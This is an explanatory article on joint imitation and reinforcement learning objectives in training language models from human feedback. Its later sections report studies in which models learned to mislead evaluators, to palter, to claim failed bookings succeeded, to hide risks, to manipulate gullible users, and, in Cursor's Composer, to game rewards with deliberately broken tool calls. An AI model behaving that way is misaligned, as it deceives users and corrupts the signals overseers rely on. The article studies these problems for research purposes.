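# Combining Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Objectives in Training from Human Feedback

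## Learning from examples, learning from rewards, and human feedback

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two of the main ways to train an AI model to act. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce recorded examples of someone's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own behaviour, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use both, usually one after the other. A joint objective combines them in a single training run, so the model learns to imitate the examples and to score highly at the same time. Human feedback can be part of either method, because people write many of the examples and give many of the scores. In some designs, the score depends on how well a person performs after reading the model's output.

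### Language models as policies

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in each situation. The probability of output $y$ in situation $x$ is usually written $\pi(y \mid x)$. For a self-driving car, $x$ might be a camera image and $y$ a turn of the steering wheel.

The term fits language models too. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, treated a text generator as an agent whose action at each step is the choice of the next word. Current models choose tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the prompt and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the software draws one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

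$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

An answer of 300 tokens is 300 decisions, each of which depends on the earlier ones. One can also treat the whole answer as a single action, which is often simpler when the score arrives only at the end.

### Imitation

The standard way to imitate is maximum likelihood: adjust the model's parameters until the demonstrator's recorded outputs are as probable as possible under the model. (The demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour the model copies.) Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities is awkward, so in practice training lowers the negative logarithm of the product, called the cross-entropy loss:

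$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the demonstrator's answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30, or 3.10. The token with probability 0.1 contributes about three quarters of the loss, and training pushes hardest to raise its probability.

Behaviour cloning applies this to actions in general. A model is trained on pairs of situation and action collected from a demonstrator, and learns to predict the action from the situation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that the learner never sees a reward and that the definition does not require the demonstrator to be good at the task. The method is attractive in practice because showing a robot how to grasp a cup is often easier than writing a formula for a good grasp. Training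 is also steadier because the model does not have to find good behaviour by trial and error.

The model trains only on situations from the demonstrator's runs, but in use it faces situations that arise from its own actions. A small mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has had no practice and is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these compounding errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. If a model errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the demonstrator's situations, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own, rather than the $T\epsilon$ one might expect.

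Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give an exact formula for one such case, a sequence prediction task in which each prediction feeds into the next. At an error rate of 1%, the formula yields about 0.5 mistakes over 10 steps instead of 0.1, and about 29 over 100 steps instead of 1. Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the model act, asks the demonstrator for the right action in each situation the model reached, adds those answers to the training data and trains the model again. If the demonstrator could recover from a mistake within a few steps, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to the length of the task. DAgger requires the demonstrator to be available throughout training.

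For text, Ranzato and colleagues call the same mismatch exposure bias. In training the model is given only correct preceding words, but in use it is given its own. Ranzato and colleagues also explain why a simple fix goes wrong. Suppose a developer feeds the model some of its own words during training but keeps the original text as the target. If that text is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is still "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" twice.

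Compounding errors are a real hazard of cloning, but their severity depends on the task and the loss, and is less settled than the older papers suggest. Foster and colleagues redid the analysis for the logarithmic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss above, and looked at whole runs of behaviour instead of single steps. They proved that if a demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. The result requires that the total reward stays within a fixed range, that the model can represent the demonstrator's behaviour, and that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Policies cloned for a simulated walking robot and for an Atari game did no worse on longer tasks, and small text-generation tests gave mostly similar, though less clear, results. Human writers do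 vary in what they do, however, and for such demonstrators the quadratic growth can return if the possible reward rises with length.

### Reinforcement

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, which removes the mismatch between training and use. It also needs no examples of good answers, only a way to score the answers the model produces. The goal is to increase the expected reward, which is the average score $r(x, y)$ over the outputs that the model would produce.

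Neural networks learn by following derivatives, and here lies an apparent obstacle. The score may be a rater's verdict or the result of running a program, and neither has a derivative. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that none is needed. His family of algorithms, REINFORCE, works as follows. Sample an output from the model, score it, work out which change in the parameters would raise the log-probability of that output, and make that change in proportion to the score minus a baseline:

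$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \,(r - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\alpha$ for a small step size and $b$ for the baseline. An output that scores above the baseline becomes more probable, and one that scores below it becomes less so. Leaving the baseline aside, the reason this works fits on one line:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

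The left side is the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The right side is an average over the model's own outputs, so it can be estimated from random samples. The derivative applies only to the model's log-probability, not to the reward, so the reward can be anything that yields a number, such as a thumbs-up, a passed software test, or a won game. Ranzato and colleagues used the method to train directly on BLEU and ROUGE, which are not differentiable. These metrics score translations and summaries by counting word sequences shared with a reference text.

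Subtracting a baseline from the reward can make individual updates much less noisy, as a small example shows. Take a model with one adjustable number $s$ that currently gives answers A and B a 50% chance each. Raising $s$ makes A more likely; the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A scores 10 and B scores 9. Leaving out the step size, which multiplies every update, drawing A with no baseline moves $s$ up by 5 and drawing B moves it down by 4.5. The average is +0.25, which is correct, but each individual update is nearly all noise. With a baseline of 9.5, either draw moves $s$ up by exactly 0.25. Williams proved that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the output just sampled.

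A common baseline is the running average of past rewards. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, also tested a more precise one, which samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average score of the other answers as the baseline for each. They compared simple methods of this family with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a more elaborate algorithm that was then the usual choice for language models. A basic version of REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset. They argue that a language model at this stage has already learned from a great deal of text, so it concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step and the updates are not very noisy. By contrast, a model that starts from random parameters will almost never produce a sentence worth rewarding, because the vocabulary of 10,000 words that Ranzato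 and colleagues take as typical allows $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences.

Imitation and REINFORCE both adjust the model by raising the log-probability of particular outputs. Imitation uses the demonstrator's outputs and weights them equally, while REINFORCE uses the model's own outputs and weights each according to its score, with a negative weight if the score falls below the baseline.

### KL divergence and its two directions

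Both kinds of training raise the question of how far the model is from some other policy. The usual measure is KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outputs,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because it averages over the outputs of whichever distribution comes first.

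In this example, a user makes an ambiguous request, and the assistant can either answer at once or ask what the user means. The table gives both divergences, calculated with natural logarithms, for two ways a model can differ from the demonstrator.

| Case | Demonstrator asks | Model asks | KL(demonstrator, model) | KL(model, demonstrator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model has nearly lost a habit of the demonstrator | 50% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
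| Model has a habit that the demonstrator almost never shows | 1% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

KL(demonstrator, model) is large when the model leaves out something the demonstrator does, and KL(model, demonstrator) is large when the model does something the demonstrator would not. If the model in the top row never asked, KL(demonstrator, model) would be infinite, while KL(model, demonstrator) would rise only to 0.69.

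When a model can match its target perfectly, both measures have their minimum at the same place. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes that they favour different solutions when it cannot. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates this with a teacher whose distribution has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Minimising KL(teacher, student) gives a broad hump covering both peaks, which is called mode-covering behaviour. Minimising KL(student, teacher) gives a narrow hump that fits only one peak, which is called mode-seeking behaviour.

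Cross-entropy training is a covering objective. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the loss as KL(data, model) plus a constant that training cannot change. A model trained this way must therefore keep some probability on everything in its data. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that this requirement also spreads probability over sequences that are not in the data, which gives the model its range but also allows poor outputs.

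Computing KL(model, demonstrator) requires the probability that the demonstrator would have given to the model's output, and no human writer can supply that number. Developers therefore measure against a reference policy, a fixed model that usually comes from imitation training and can compute a probability for any text. In reinforcement training, they commonly subtract a multiple of KL(model, reference) from the reward to discourage outputs that the reference would almost never produce. They can also use the opposite direction, KL(reference, model). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both on mathematical reasoning with a small open model and got better results from KL(model, reference), probably because KL(reference, model) kept the model's choices more spread out than was useful.

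### The usual order of training

Language models use nearly all of their training data in the first stage, pretraining, where they learn to predict ordinary text with the cross-entropy loss. The open model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 100 billion more with an emphasis on science and reasoning. The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), applies the same loss to example answers to instructions. This turns a model that can continue a text into one that answers questions.

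In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) considered tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Asking a person to score every attempt would have taken far too long, so they showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives each clip a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one clip to the other. If one clip scores one point higher, that chance is about 73%. They then used reinforcement learning to train the robot to get higher scores from the reward model. It learned the backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

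This approach became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when it was applied to text. Raters compare answers from the SFT model, developers train a reward model on those preferences, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to increase the reward, usually with the KL penalty. Some developers replace the last two steps with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Commercial practice still follows the same general outline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning, and includes selecting preferred answers among the tasks crowd workers do to help improve the company's models.

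A reward model is unnecessary where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers chose checkable rewards because every prompt in their reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous test, and a learned reward model would have added noise. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, writes that after pretraining, a model gets form from SFT, taste from preference tuning against a learned judge, and judgment from reinforcement learning scored by a program. Instella-MoE went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order.

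The order is a convention that developers do not always follow. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, skipped the separate supervised stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had learned to behave as though it had been given a helpful prompt. They also updated the reward model and the policy about once a week with new comparisons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such repeated updates as normal in production, where developers keep revising the preference data and the reward models.

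Ordinary training thus already uses both examples and rewards, but mostly one after the other. Developers usually drop the imitation loss before reinforcement learning begins. Imitation still affects this later stage through the starting parameters and, if developers use one, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

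## Treating an output as an action that a person responds to

The formulas so far assign a reward to the output itself, but an output often matters only because of what somebody does with it. Directions are good if the driver arrives, and a hint is good if the student then solves the problem. A developer can train for this by treating the output as an action, letting a person respond, and computing the reward from the response.

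The model receives a situation $x$ and outputs a message $m$, drawn from its policy $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$. A person sees $m$ and takes an action $h$ with probability $p(h \mid x, m)$. The reward $R(x, h)$ is a downstream reward, meaning that the message affects it only through what the person does. The person acts once, after the message, whereas in an assistance game the person and the AI both act, and only the person knows the goal.

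### The person as part of the environment

The expected reward averages over the model's messages and over the person's responses to each one:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid x) \sum_h p(h \mid x, m)\, R(x, h)$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the policy. For a given message, the person's response does not depend on them, so the step that produced REINFORCE works here too:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi_\theta,\; h \sim p}\left[ R(x, h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x) \right]$$

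In practice, the developer shows a person a sampled message, computes the reward from what the person does, and makes the usual update. This doesn't require a formula for how people react, because the person is part of the environment, like the road in a driving task.

The derivation assumes that people's reactions stay the same as the model changes. But someone who has used an adviser for a month knows how far to trust it and may respond to the same words differently than they did at first. The formula leaves this effect out, so the developer has to keep collecting new responses.

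The other cost is noise. Write $\bar r(x, m)$ for the average reward that follows message $m$. For a given situation, the variance of the reward splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}\left(\bar r(x, m)\right) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x, m)\right]$$

The first part comes from differences between messages, which is what training needs, and the second comes from people responding differently to the same message. Suppose one hint gives students a 55% chance of solving a problem and another gives them 50%. It takes about 800 students for each hint before that difference reaches two standard errors. The more precise baseline from the last section, which averages over several answers to the same prompt, is also harder to use, because a student who has just solved a problem cannot try it again as if it were new.

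Developers can get more responses for the same money from a human model, which is trained to stand in for people. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) uses a simulated reader in this way. A model that has been through SFT writes a long answer, the reader uses it to forecast the answer to a related question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer. The reward is −0.22 if that probability was 80% and −1.61 if it was 20%, so text that makes readers confident in a wrong answer gets a low reward.

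### Four scores for one piece of advice

A traveller with two heavy suitcases asks for the fastest train to the airport. The model answers, "Take the 9:40 and change at Central. You will be there at 10:50." The answer matches the timetable, but the change allows four minutes and involves a flight of stairs, so the traveller misses the connection and then the plane.

| Measure | What happens | Score (0 to 1) |
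|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The timetable confirms the answer | 1 |
| Approval reward | The traveller gives it four stars out of five on the spot | 0.8 |
| Predicted satisfaction | A reward model trained on past ratings expects three stars, because raters usually like longer answers | 0.6 |
| Downstream reward | The traveller misses the flight | 0 |

Recommending a slower, direct train would have been the wrong answer to the question but would have earned the full downstream reward. A lie might earn it too, because downstream reward does not require the message to be true. For example, a traveller who is always late could catch the direct train because the model gave a departure time ten minutes too early.

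The gradient formula is the same for approval and downstream reward, since giving stars is also something a person does. The two kinds of signal differ in whether $h$ is a verdict on the message or an act with consequences of its own. Some signals fall in between, such as a programmer pressing a key to accept a suggested line of code.

### Why the best advice can differ from the best play

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a small example in the comments on *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, a proposal for training a model with an imitation loss and a reward together. Imagine advising someone who plays rock-paper-scissors. The safe strategy is to play each move a third of the time, because no opponent can then gain an edge. But this player dislikes paper and, when told to play it, plays rock a third of the time. They follow all other advice. If the adviser recommends paper,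 scissors and rock with probabilities $a_P$, $a_S$ and $a_R$, the player's moves come out as

$$\text{paper} = \tfrac{2}{3} a_P, \qquad \text{scissors} = a_S, \qquad \text{rock} = a_R + \tfrac{1}{3} a_P$$

Setting each of these to 1/3 gives the best advice, which is to recommend paper 1/2 of the time, scissors 1/3 and rock 1/6. The advice has to be uneven for the person to play each move equally often.

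A model that copies ideal play would recommend each move a third of the time. The player would then play rock 4/9 of the time, scissors 3/9 and paper 2/9. An opponent who noticed could play paper every round, winning four games in nine and losing three. The advice that gives the player the best results is a worse imitation of ideal play, with a cross-entropy loss of 1.19 compared with 1.10 for a perfect copy. No advice is best for both imitation and the player's results, so a joint objective has to trade one against the other.

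Copying this player would be even worse. If the model learned to recommend whatever the player did after the previous round of advice, it would recommend paper a third less often each time. Shah raised the example because, in the proposal, a person responds to the model's outputs before any reward is given. The same happens in amplification when a developer rewards a subanswer according to how it is used. The proposal's author was not very worried, because training was mostly supposed to end in imitation. The conflict remains for a system that keeps the reward, and its size depends on the person's biases, since an unbiased player would need no correction.

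### When approval rises and correctness does not

Approval rewards have a different weakness, because an answer can get a good rating by looking right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using automatic rewards that imitated human judgment. Paid evaluators then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After reinforcement learning, the share of outputs they approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, while correctness barely changed. They accepted 65% to 70% of wrong answers about the stories, compared with 41% to 47% before, and 48% of wrong programs, compared with 30% before. Models trained on actual correctness misled people much less.

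The story result is weaker than it looks. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. Under these conditions a model can learn to sound right with little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two story setups, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

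They also switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. When they kept those changes but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the human study. The programming setup had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but how strong the effect is in a properly built system remains uncertain.

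*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split in a shopping task. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, but all four kinds of misleading language measured became more common, including paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A reward based on whether the customer ended up with the right product would catch at least some paltering, which a check for correctness would miss.

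### Hindsight simulation

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a reward of that kind in *RLHS*. They observe that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences the guess. They therefore collect the rating after the person has acted and seen a simulated result.

Let $s$ be the true state of the world and $z$ the person's state of mind after the conversation. $EU(s, z)$ is the average utility that follows when a person in state $z$ acts in world $s$, with later rewards discounted. Liang and colleagues define two values:

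$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z)\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[EU(s, z)\right]$$

In foresight value, the state of the world comes from the person's own belief $b$, while in hindsight value it comes from $P^W$, the belief of a world model (a model that simulates outcomes) that has not seen the conversation. The conversation can change what the person does in both cases, but it can change the apparent outcome of that action only in foresight value.

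Suppose a television has a 10% chance of meeting a customer's requirement, and buying it is worth +1 if it meets the requirement and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot insists that the television meets the requirement, and the customer buys it, 95% convinced. The foresight value uses the customer's belief, so it is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. The hindsight value uses the actual chance, so it is 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8. Training on the hindsight value therefore punishes the false claim that training on the foresight value would reward.

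The experiments tested the method in three advice settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. Each conversation involved three generated options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the features, some of which were marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer, the outcome and the rating. Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 test cases.

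Utility was zero if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase didn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest product that met the requirement, divided by the price paid. In the main version of the method, called partial hindsight, customers learned only about what they had bought, while in another version, called oracle hindsight, they got full information.

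With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO in the simulated shop, ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Since the lowest possible utility is −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. The pattern was the same in the restaurant and course settings and with DPO, which gave a utility of −0.51 with immediate ratings and 0.18 with hindsight. In one conversation about three televisions, none of which had 8K resolution, the model trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two had it, while the hindsight model said that none did.

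Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could keep or return it. Finally, all participants rated the service again.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
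|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned products | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for a developer because it shows that on-the-spot ratings could not distinguish a chatbot that left most of its buyers with regrets from one that did not. The study is a modest test, since the chatbots' replies were written in advance, the requirements were assigned, and nobody was spending their own money. The simulated ratings used in training seem to have been a fair substitute, at least in this shop. In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority of participants in all ten scenarios and made the same purchase decision 95% of the time.

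Partial hindsight also doesn't lower the reward for a bad outcome that the person never discovers. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. One machine had them for $950 and another for $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended the $950 machine as the only one that qualified. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain.

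### Training on what real users do next

Several companies now train on the behaviour of real users. The simplest published example is the Tab model in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, which suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

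Programmers can accept a suggestion with one keystroke, and often do so before running the code. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, also trains on users' responses, but its developers judge the result over a longer period. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that they could release a newly trained version every five hours. In live tests, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The developers train on real users partly because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. The signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

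Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. The developers had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so it learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The developers then counted broken calls as failures and changed the reward for edits.

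Meta has published the largest comparison with pure imitation. Its advertising software rewrites an advertiser's text, and the first versions of the model learned only from example rewrites. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward model on past ads that differed only in their text, so that it favoured the text with the higher click rate. They then used PPO to maximise

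$$r(x, y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \alpha\, \mathrm{length}(y)$$

where the last term discourages long ads. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, the click rate was 6.7% higher than with the imitation model, or about 3.3% instead of 3.1% (p = 0.03). Advertisers also created 18.5% more variations of their ads.

Real behaviour is so noisy that telling a 3.3% click rate from a 3.1% one by two standard errors takes about 62,000 views of each ad. Jiang and colleagues say that purchases are closer to the real goal but too rare to work with. Detecting the same relative improvement in an event 50 times rarer takes about 50 times as many views. The advertiser also chooses the text before any reader can click, but the reward measures only the reader's response.

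A person's response can also serve as a demonstration. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) recorded the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud left in place after accepting, editing or overriding a suggestion, and trained the model to produce that code directly. This is imitation learning with $h$ as the target. Over five months of refinements to the method, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The approach works because the programmer's response is what the model should have written. It would not help the rock-paper-scissors adviser, whose best output differs from the player's best move. Dong and colleagues also warn that the code people leave in place is sometimes a quick hack.

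Ratings from real users are still approval rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would mark a response with a heart. Users do this for about 0.1% of messages. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Under strong optimisation, the model also began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!"

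### Dependence, manipulation and late outcomes

Suppose a tutor is rewarded for its students' homework scores. If it gives away the answers, students average 95% on homework and 50% on a later exam that they sit alone. If it explains the material instead, they average 80% on homework and 70% on the exam. The tutor earns more reward by giving away the answers, even though its students then do worse on their own. More generally, a reward that measures people's performance only while they have an adviser's help will favour making them dependent on that help, if that is the easiest way to raise the score.

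The remedy is to measure some outcomes without the adviser, but many convenient signals are measured while people still have it. Jiang and colleagues suggest test scores and engagement as possible rewards for teaching material, and these could conflict. Han and colleagues list a user's return the next day among the signals a developer might choose, but people return both when they are satisfied and when they can no longer manage on their own.

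Manipulation is harder to rule out, because $R(x, h)$ does not depend on how the message produced the action. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In one setting, the user did not see that a booking had failed, and the model learned to claim success because the user then gave good feedback. Basing the reward on whether the user ended up with a ticket would have removed that incentive.

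Waiting did not help in another of their settings. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decided and rated the rest of the conversation. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience at first and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users took the harmful step. The reward depended on what happened after the advice, but it came before the harm. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, since few people would react that way.

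A further experiment suggests that a few vulnerable users might be enough for a model to learn to manipulate them. When only 2% of simulated users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour in them. It treated everyone else properly, so an average over all users would hide the problem. Mixing in safety training had little effect. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The imitation part of a joint objective scores the message itself, so it can penalise a manipulative message even when the reward does not.

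Outcomes that arrive months later raise a problem of measurement. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on what a developer misses by stopping early. Suppose the reward can vary by at most $D$ per step, and each step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Stopping $N$ steps after the conversation then changes the measured difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} D}{1 - \gamma}$$

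The largest possible difference is $D/(1-\gamma)$, and stopping observation after step $N$ can miss up to a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of it. With daily steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, that fraction is 73% after 30 days and 2.5% after a year.

Waiting a year is rarely practical. Policy gradient updates require responses to the current model's messages, and Cursor's Tab team takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect them. If the outcome took six months, the developer could make only two such updates a year, unless it trained on reactions to a model it had long since replaced. Many other things also affect the result over that time. Dong and colleagues say that identifying which suggestion contributed to code that took days or weeks to finish is an open problem, and Han and colleagues report that long-term signals, such as whether users stay, are much harder to predict than hearts.

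Simulating outcomes avoids the wait, but the reward is then only as accurate as the simulator. A weak simulator was enough in the shopping task. Average utility after PPO was 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, compared with 0.18 when a model ten times its size did. But checking a television against a list of features is about as easy as simulation gets. Predicting how a change of career will work out for a particular person is much harder, and errors in that prediction would make the reward wrong too.

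## Why combine the two: what each lacks alone

A perfect copy of a person never does anything the person wouldn't do, which makes imitation attractive to anyone worried about what a model might do. Paul Christiano, first author of the backflip study, set out the main objection in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. Together with Christiano's other writing on the subject, it comes to three premises:

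1. Copying a demonstrator exactly can be harder than doing the task.
2. A learner that lacks some of the demonstrator's abilities must therefore settle for an approximate copy.
3. An approximate copy need not keep what made the original good.

### The block tower

In Christiano's example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person builds the tower in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to build the tower, and the person never takes that long, but the robot can make the pile collapse just as the person does.

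| What the robot does | Chance of doing the same as the person | KL(robot, person) | Towers built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | 100% |
| Always lets the pile collapse | 5% | 3.00 | 0% |

By both measures, failing every time is the better imitation. Cross-entropy training also favors failure, because the robot can't reduce its loss on the 95% of trials that show a fast tower, only on the 5% that show a collapse. The developer wants slow, successful stacking, which none of the demonstrations show.

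The result depends on counting slow stacking as a completely different action from fast stacking. If the developer compared only the final position of the blocks, slow stacking would be an excellent copy, with a divergence of 0.05. But to choose that comparison, the developer has to decide that the standing tower matters and the speed doesn't, which is close to writing a reward. Christiano accepts that it is sensible to fall back on a reward, but he also looks for ways to fix imitation itself, such as "meeting halfway", in which the demonstrator adapts to what the learner can do.

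### Is copying harder than doing the task?

A maths problem can have millions of correct written solutions. To copy a particular mathematician, a model must learn how often that person would write each one, but to get full marks it needs to write only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory on this difference and proves that maximum likelihood can fail even when the demonstrator is always right.

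In a small example, a learner sees one question many times, and the demonstrator always gives answer A. The learner must choose between two candidate lists of correct answers, one with 100 entries and one with 101, that have only A in common. It assumes that demonstrators pick at random from the correct list. The shorter list gives A a probability of 1/100 and the longer one 1/101, so maximum likelihood chooses the shorter list, however many demonstrations the learner sees. If the longer list is the correct one, the learner picks at random from the shorter list and is wrong 99% of the time, whereas repeating A would always have been right.

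Joshi and colleagues also give a method that avoids this. It keeps a weight for every candidate definition of a correct answer and gives the answer with the most total weight. After each demonstration, it drops the definitions that the demonstration contradicts and doubles the weight of any remaining definition under which the method's answer was wrong. With 1,024 candidates and a demonstrator who is always right, it makes at most 10 mistakes. The method uses no reward, so the theory is an argument against copying the demonstrator's habits but not against learning from demonstrations. It is hard to see how to use it directly on a large neural network, though, since every possible setting of the parameters would need its own weight.

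An inexact copy also does worse on long outputs. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning assumes that the model can represent the demonstrator. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped that assumption and compared the trained model with the best policy it could have represented. They showed that for any objective in the style of next-token prediction, the factor by which the trained model can fall short grows at least in proportion to sequence length. Other methods could keep the factor constant if computation were unlimited.

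### What an approximate copy keeps

Christiano claims that nothing guarantees which parts of the original an approximate copy will preserve. This is weaker than the claim that approximate copies are generally worthless, to which large language models are an obvious counterexample. No model predicts human text exactly, yet pretraining by prediction alone taught these models grammar, many facts and a good deal of programming.

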